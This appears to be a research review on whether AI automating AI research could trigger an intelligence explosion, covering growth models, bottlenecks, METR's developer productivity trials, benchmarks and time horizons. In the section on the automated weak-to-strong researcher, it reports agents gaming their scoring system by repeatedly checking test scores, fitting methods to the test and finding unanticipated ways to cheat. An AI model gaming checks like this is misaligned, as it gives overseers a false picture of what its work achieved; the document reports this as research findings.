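Companies can reduce the delay from long training runs by improving a model after its main run and by training more efficiently, so that a model reaches the same level sooner. How far these methods can go is unknown. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements first. For example, an agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but a better scaffold can help only so much if the model stays the same.

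Experiments also often have to run in sequence, because the result of one determines what is worth trying next. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) tries to add this constraint to the growth models, which put no limit on how much research can happen at once.

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, adds another quantity to the models, "parallelization technology". This is the means of dividing up research, doing the parts at the same time and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. At any moment, this technology limits how many workers research can absorb.

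What happens after full automation depends on how fast the technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the earlier equations still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, an explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without setting off continuing acceleration. An *r* above 1 therefore isn't enough to show that the loop will explode. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable and objects mainly to how confidently people forecast its timing.

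AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Switching from people to AI could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once. But today's copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to think more differently from each other than members of a human team do.

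Nobody has measured how many agents can work on the same problem before they start duplicating each other's work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. The test would also show how much that number rises with better coordination software.

The limit arrives much sooner while people direct the agents, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects. A researcher who uses three or four agents gains a lot. Some can get more out of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. AI could set the tasks instead, but Lambert expects it to run into the same problem, because similar models come up with similar ideas.

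### The last tasks left to people

Setting tasks is one of many jobs that could delay the rest. By Amdahl's law, as other steps are automated, the step that is hardest to automate increasingly limits the overall pace.

Tadepalli derives how high research output can go if AI has unlimited compute for its own tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, output is at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the same people would produce alone, where σ is now the elasticity between tasks instead of between labour and compute. With σ at zero, automating 90% of the tasks allows at most a tenfold gain, and automating 99% a hundredfold one. At Tadepalli's own value of 0.61, automating 90% already allows a gain of about 370-fold. Whether the last tenth of the work is a serious obstacle therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for AI research.

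The formula also shows how rapid automation could escape the bottleneck. If σ is zero, halving the human share every year doubles the ceiling every year, a fast but constant growth rate. For the growth rate to rise, each halving must take less time than the last. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, automation escapes the bottlenecks if it is fast enough. But Chan and colleagues admit that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would hold back the rest.

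Some evidence suggests that tasks requiring novelty and research judgment are likely to be automated last. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, found that AI did well on familiar software tasks with clear feedback, but that reported scores reached only about 37–39% on tests built from novel research code. The survey dates from May, so those scores are probably already out of date. The weaknesses it lists may last longer: filling in unstated assumptions, designing informative experiments and judging whether a result matters. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's law to make the same argument, that the novel part of a job limits how much AI can speed up the whole job.

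In the "expanding pie" view, research keeps needing something new from people. The weakness of this view is that AI may be able to do the new work too. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI already predicts which research ideas will succeed better than human experts do. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two participants thought this kind of judgement was the real bottleneck, because AI can generate many ideas but has to tell the good ones from the bad.

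### Improvement where success is hard to check

Computers can check many of the results in AI research, so the loop could speed up AI research without speeding up other fields. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even full automation of AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

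Reed observes that AI gets good at what it can practise. Companies now build many of their training environments one at a time, and at one supplier an engineer may spend a week on a single failure of a frontier model. Programming was a favourable case because the internet holds vast amounts of code. For most other work, it holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

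Data are a problem for the loop more generally. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models have partly avoided this shortage by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that pass a check. A reader of Lambert's essay replied that new models will produce ever better synthetic data of this kind, in practically unlimited amounts. That argument is good for mathematics but much weaker for running a company or testing a drug, where finding out whether an attempt worked requires slow, expensive testing in the real world.

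Reed considers several solutions to this problem and finds limits to each. An AI that learns more from each example still needs examples. People who build simulations have to know what success looks like, and automatic graders often get this wrong even in programming. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that such graders accept on one popular benchmark. Some of the information doesn't exist yet, because customers, voters and rivals reveal what they want only by reacting to what they are offered. Reed concludes that broad superhuman ability will require wide use of AI in the economy, which takes time.

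The most serious objection is that the loop might produce an AI that can learn a new job from a few weeks' experience, without needing a stock of examples beforehand. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow system working to raise benchmark scores could discover a highly efficient way to keep learning during use, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

Reed doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could recognise such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Human evolution is a partial counterexample. Our ability to learn evolved without being tested on law, chess or programming, yet it carried over to all three. However, it evolved in a rich physical and social world, which a data centre lacks.

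AI companies' models are already used in many kinds of work, and if customers share the results, the missing examples will accumulate while the loop runs. In that case, Reed's argument predicts a delay before general ability rather than a permanent limit. It also allows for a narrow takeoff, which could have large effects, for example in computer security, long before AI can manage a company.

### Friction

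Lambert agrees that AI is already speeding up its own development and expects large gains from it, but thinks each turn of the loop loses too much to friction for progress to take off. Lambert calls this "lossy self-improvement" and expects the trend to be closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert also argues that only a narrow part of research can be automated. Agents are good at improving one metric, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers balance many goals at once, and a model with lower test error isn't always more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially in doing so without making the model worse at other things. He remembers the excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, but says it never changed the work of researchers like him. Company leaders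 also decide which projects get chips, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to let AI spend billions of dollars' worth of compute without their involvement.

Lambert trains models, so these are informed judgements, but he does not estimate how large the losses are. The growth models already include diminishing returns and duplicated work, and a loop that wastes most of its effort can still accelerate if the rest is enough to keep *r*ε above 1. METR's economists considered similar bottlenecks, including data, training compute and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Some of the friction also comes from company policy, and a company that fears losing to a rival may give AI more control over chips.

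Progress could also be dangerously fast without accelerating. Ord gives the example of a loop that makes AI research ten times faster and then stops speeding it up. On a graph, the trend would keep its old shape, but each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress.

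## Controlled trials of AI-assisted programming

The growth models depend on a figure for uplift, but the fourfold uplift at Anthropic is its staff's own guess. A randomised controlled trial is a better measure because it randomly assigns who may use AI, or on which tasks, so a consistent difference in speed should come from the AI. The best-known trials tested programming, which is only part of AI research but the part where AI has helped most.

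### Early gains

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial from May and June 2022 in which 95 freelance programmers were asked to write a simple web server as quickly as they could. Of these, 45 chosen at random could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

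The task suited the tool because it was a toy exercise with no existing code to understand, and the programmers could see the twelve tests their server had to pass. They earned $160 for finishing within half an hour but only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, and nobody judged the quality of the code beyond the tests. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

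Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer then tested Copilot in the ordinary work of 4,867 of their developers, with each company giving a random subset early access. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the three experiments together and found that developers using the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers adopted the tool more often and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works.

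AI's effect on programmers' productivity seems to depend heavily on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity, measuring each effect as the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The effect was large in laboratory studies, at 0.73, but only 0.19 inside companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Neither of the last two differs reliably from zero.

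The combined effect did not grow as Maier and colleagues added studies published up to 2025, although the models improved a lot over those years. This is weak evidence about agents, because a running average changes slowly as new results are added and the most common tool in the studies was Copilot. The studies are also hard to compare because researchers disagree about what to measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, while a single study typically uses about five.

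### Experienced developers in code they know well

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which addressed two weaknesses of earlier trials. First, set exercises differ from ordinary work, and a simple web server probably resembles much of the code that models learn from. Second, counts of finished tasks or lines of code can rise without more getting done, because AI may write wordier code or people may split a job into smaller pieces. METR therefore used real work, and the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

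METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. Their projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their own working times, including time spent on changes after code review, and usually recorded their screens.

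The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they needed 80 minutes with it, but they needed 119. They therefore believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was measured at 0.84, an overestimate of about 50%. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average time reduction of 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%.

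The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their large error was specifically about AI's effect. People in the 2022 Copilot trial erred in the other direction, guessing a gain of 35% when the measured gain was 56%. In both trials, each person did a given task either with or without AI and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. When METR (2026) surveyed people about the value AI added to their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap between estimated and measured gains.

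Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five of them:

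- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked background knowledge that the developers had never written down.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspected that the developers were still learning to use the tools. More than half had never used Cursor, and the one with over 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, replied that some earlier trials had found gains among people with no more experience, and that over 90% of METR's developers had already used language models. The developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, though this doesn't rule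 out skills that take hundreds of hours to learn.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings, and said it was consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. AI research includes work similar to that of METR's developers, such as maintaining a company's training software, as well as small new projects, such as writing a short script for an experiment.

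### Why the follow-up went wrong

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code were spreading among developers. Ten people from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The table compares them with those of the first trial, and its last column converts the change in time into uplift.

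| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the real effect. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that AI went from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up in less than a year.

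The first problem was recruitment. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused to join. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI, so the trial lost some of the people who were most important to measure.

When METR surveyed the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

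Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and that AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by staying away or withholding a task. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some developers may have dropped out because of the lower pay.

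Agents also made it harder for developers to say how long each task had taken, because developers could work on something else while an agent ran, and some used several agents at once. If they counted the same hour towards two tasks, AI-assisted work would look slower than it was.

More data went missing after tasks were randomly assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Some also said that the quality of their finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions, so the completion times might not be for comparable work.

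METR thinks the main selection effects make its estimates too low. It believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), tried to estimate how large the error could be. AI reduced the time by 6% in the whole sample, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have resembled the best cases in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25. The true figure could still be much higher, because the missing tasks could include some that AI shortens from 20 hours to two, a far larger saving than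 in the best cases TFD used.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's developers had to finish each task to their project's usual standard, so their times included correcting the AI's mistakes. Many benchmarks leave this work out. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an AI solves one if its code passes automatic tests. In early 2025, the best models could solve about half of them without help, which is partly why the slowdown surprised METR.

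Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and two of the researchers behind the developer trials investigated this difference for METR (2026). They asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written solutions that the maintainers' projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

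The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions the second time, so their decisions were partly subjective. Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers approved 34% of its code. Even so, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests was not good enough to merge. Some of it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or did not solve the problem.

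The half of the AI's work that fell short may still have been useful, because a developer could have asked the model to fix the code. In the study, each model had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Maintainers' scores also appeared to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when the comparison included only the best models of their time.

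AI researchers may not care whether code they will run only once follows an open-source project's style rules. But they need the code to work as they intended, because a hidden bug can make a bad idea look good. Checking for such bugs uses up some of the time that AI saved.

Checking also takes other people's time, which METR's trials did not count. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study without random assignment, followed 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over to the companies' software output. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

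### When nobody wants to work without AI

A control group needs people who are able and willing to work without AI, and regular use of AI makes people less likely to be either. As the follow-up showed, measured uplift is too low when some people refuse to work without AI, but it may be too high among those who take part. Rush pointed out that heavy AI users might become worse at programming without it, so a trial would find a larger speed-up even if the AI had not improved. They may also have organised their work around agents, so taking the agents away disrupts more than the coding.

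AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. With agents, people build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing the results of one experiment. A trial limited to tasks they would have done anyway leaves out the value of this new work. But valuing the work by how long it would have taken by hand exaggerates the gain, because nobody would have spent that long on it.

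This is a problem for methods without a control group. In an exploratory study by METR (2026), a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions between seven METR staff and Claude Code and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. The researcher considers this result a soft upper bound and believes the true uplift is substantially lower.

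Counting lines of code is also misleading. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) reanalyzed data on ten developers from the first trial who had done some tasks with AI allowed and others without it. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed, even though AI made the developers in that trial slower on average. Some of the increase in code output that AI companies report may also come from writing more lines per task.

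METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

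The pilot directly measures how much a new model adds over an older one, which is what the loop depends on. It does not measure how much faster either model makes people than no AI. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15% more research effort per point on the capabilities index. If Fable 5 made all research effort 1.8 times as large, it would meet that threshold as long as it scored no more than about four points above Opus 4.6. If it multiplied only labour, and labour accounts for a third of research effort, the limit would be between one and two points.

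One task is far too little evidence to conclude that the loop has reached the threshold. The pilot's task also suited AI, because a script's running time gives an immediate measure of success.

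## Does AI speed up research itself? Tests in machine learning and evidence from other sciences

Like most tests of AI on research work, METR's pilot used a task with an obvious measure of success, which makes the results easy to score. But a large part of a researcher's job is deciding what to measure and what to try, and AI's lead over people shrinks as a test leaves more of those decisions open.

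### Tasks with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same task. Claude gets code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. *Automating AI Research*, a newsletter essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports the average results. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025. Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast in November, Opus 4.6 30 times in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview 52 times in April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

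The human figure is the time someone needs for a modest gain, not the best that person could do with a month, so this doesn't make Claude 13 times as good as a person. Anthropic also warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs would speed up far less. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. Between successive results, the speed-up grew by 22% to 34% a month, with no sign of levelling off by April.

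Other tests with fixed goals show similar progress. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results, which can take a researcher a lot of time. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. MLE-Bench consists of 75 past contests in which people built machine learning systems for a set problem. Clark reports that the best score on it rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

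PostTrainBench is closer to the feedback loop, because the agent has to improve another language model. The agent gets a benchmark and a small model that has been through only its main training run, and tries to raise the model's score by training it further. In spring 2026 the best agents averaged 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that AI companies' own researchers had trained from the same small models.

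That comparison is unfair in both directions. The companies were building general-purpose models, while the agents could concentrate on the one benchmark they were scored on. But the companies had teams of specialists. The agents' scores are also from the spring, and several stronger models have come out since.

### The length of task AI can finish

Tadepalli measured capability using METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time skilled people needed for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security.

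The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Researchers can work with that if they learn to recognise the tasks it reliably completes.

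The table shows how the time horizon has grown. The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The earlier values and the next two come from Anthropic. The last value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that credits it to The Information.

| Model | Period | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
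| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week |

By spring 2026, METR had too few hard tasks left to measure the best models, and it considers time horizons above 16 hours on that task set unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's results from an expanded set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

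The trend is more reliable than any single value. Cotra, a forecaster at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and few people have done them. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and was using estimates for the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how much this matters. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to better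 people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration then may come from the choice of scale. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, so the more recent doublings are easier to compare with each other.

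The larger problem is that the tasks leave out context. Most real work depends on earlier conversations and half-remembered decisions, but METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times it uses are new to the project. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, none met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. The gap between benchmarks and real work also looks large inside AI companies. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure at 80% reliability.

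### An open problem with a score

A harder kind of test gives AI an open question whose proposed answers can still be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems that are smarter than they are, and some of their corrections will be wrong. Researchers study this by training a strong model on labels from a small, weak one and looking for methods that help the strong model outperform the weak one.

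The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's labels recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97%, after 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

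The agents did succeed on a research problem, but the result is a poor measure of how much faster AI is than people. Even if the two researchers worked eight hours on each of the seven days, they spent only 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning known methods to get a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones. A fairer test would have given people the same budget and told them to get the highest score they could.

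People also did more than one would guess from the 97% figure. They chose the problem, built the datasets and the scoring system, and gave each of the nine agents, all copies of the same model, a different starting direction. When Wen and colleagues left out those directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

The scoring system also had a weakness, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score on the test data each time. This let them fit a method to the test without access to the correct answers. In some cases they avoided the problem altogether. On a set of mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had expected some of this and worked hard to prevent it, but they still found kinds of cheating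 they had not anticipated.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it. A second method worked on the mathematics but failed on the coding. These tests used small models, the larger with 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. When the researchers tried one of the other top methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that they applied it badly, but the agents still have no demonstrated improvement to a model that people use.

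Anthropic has since given Claude a broader version of the job, in which it trains models on its own to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures. The goal still comes from the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in this kind of research to move from coming up with and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can optimize without cheating.

### Choosing what to try next

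Anthropic tested a smaller judgement, which step to take next. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026 for moments when someone took a wrong turn, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the person had done.

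At 129 such moments, the judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But the human choice had turned out badly at these moments, so even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of winning. As a check, Anthropic used 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

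Whether Claude would do better than the researcher over a whole project depends on how often researchers go wrong. Claude won 64% of comparisons where the researcher had taken a wrong turn and 20% of the others, so it would win more than half overall only if researchers took a wrong turn at over two-thirds of their decisions. That seems unlikely for people hired for their research judgement. Claude may be more valuable as a second opinion, since a researcher who is about to waste a day gains a lot from a better suggestion and can ignore a worse one. The experiment didn't test whether researchers can tell better suggestions from worse ones.

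Models have more trouble when they must also decide what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate weeks-long research projects at a leading company.

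In one of its November tests, METR had AI models design a new evaluation of AI, which is part of METR's own work. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the second shows improvement on a task that has no automatic score. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

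Ideas that look good as proposals can also prove weaker when someone tries them. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea about language models, which came from either an expert or an AI. Each project took more than 100 hours. Reviewers had rated the AI's ideas as more novel on paper. After they read about the results, their ratings of the AI's ideas fell much further than their ratings of the human ones, and the AI's advantage disappeared. The AI dates from 2024, and nobody has repeated the experiment at this scale with a current model, but the result is still a reason to distrust any comparison based only on proposals.

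At least one AI system, The AI Scientist, has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written papers on the results. The Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners described it in *Nature* in 2026. One of its three submissions passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept, which seems right, because workshops are easier to get into than the conferences that host them, and a paper can pass review without changing how anyone builds models.

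### Scientists who use AI

Studies of published papers cover far more people than any of these tests, but they cannot randomly assign who uses AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about 3 times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly 5 times as many citations.

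This does not show an uplift of 3, because ambitious scientists with large teams and plenty of data are more likely to adopt a new method and would probably have published more anyway. The study also goes back to 1980, so much of the AI in it is older machine learning, such as software that classifies images, rather than the agents that now write research code.

The study's other main finding is that, across science as a whole, research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and papers that built on it were less connected with each other. This is probably because AI is most useful where a lot of data already exist, which draws scientists towards established questions. Individual scientists can gain from this even if the field explores less. Wen and colleagues' undirected agents narrowed their work in a similar way within five days.

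Language models have also increased how much scientists write. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to detect signs of AI writing in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After authors began to use AI, they posted between 36% and 60% more manuscripts, depending on the preprint server. But the quality of the writing stopped being a useful guide to the quality of the work. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of AI, but with a worse chance in papers that had them.

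If the same happens at AI companies, the extra reports and proposals will make it harder to find the ones worth acting on. Anthropic has noticed a version of this, with its staff now producing far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

A study inside a company's laboratory, with access to AI assigned at random, could avoid most of these problems. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that had appeared to report such a study. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed company that had introduced an AI tool for inventing materials. With the tool, they supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper had attracted wide attention and praise from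 leading economists.

No outsider could have checked the data, because the company was anonymous and its records were private. Much of the best evidence about the loop is also in private company records. A precise figure from a plausible study design deserves less trust when nobody else can examine the data behind it, though keeping records private is no reason to suspect those companies of inventing anything.

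### The jump in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of a science in which AI has quickly begun to produce many new results. The successes were still modest at the start of 2026. Clark describes a team of mathematicians who used a Gemini-based system on around 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and thought one was of some wider interest.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The success rate therefore rose from about 2% to about 9% in less than a year, though the rates are only roughly comparable because the problem sets differ and "progress" is a looser standard than a solution. The number of results is still many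 times larger, and each problem took little human effort.

Several features of mathematics make this possible. The problems already exist, often in published lists, so nobody has to decide what to ask. A proof requires only reasoning, not a laboratory or training run. A computer can check a proof if it is written in a formal language, in which every step follows fixed rules. The Xena Project (2026) found that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proofs of this kind. Without this check, errors can get through. For example, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign.

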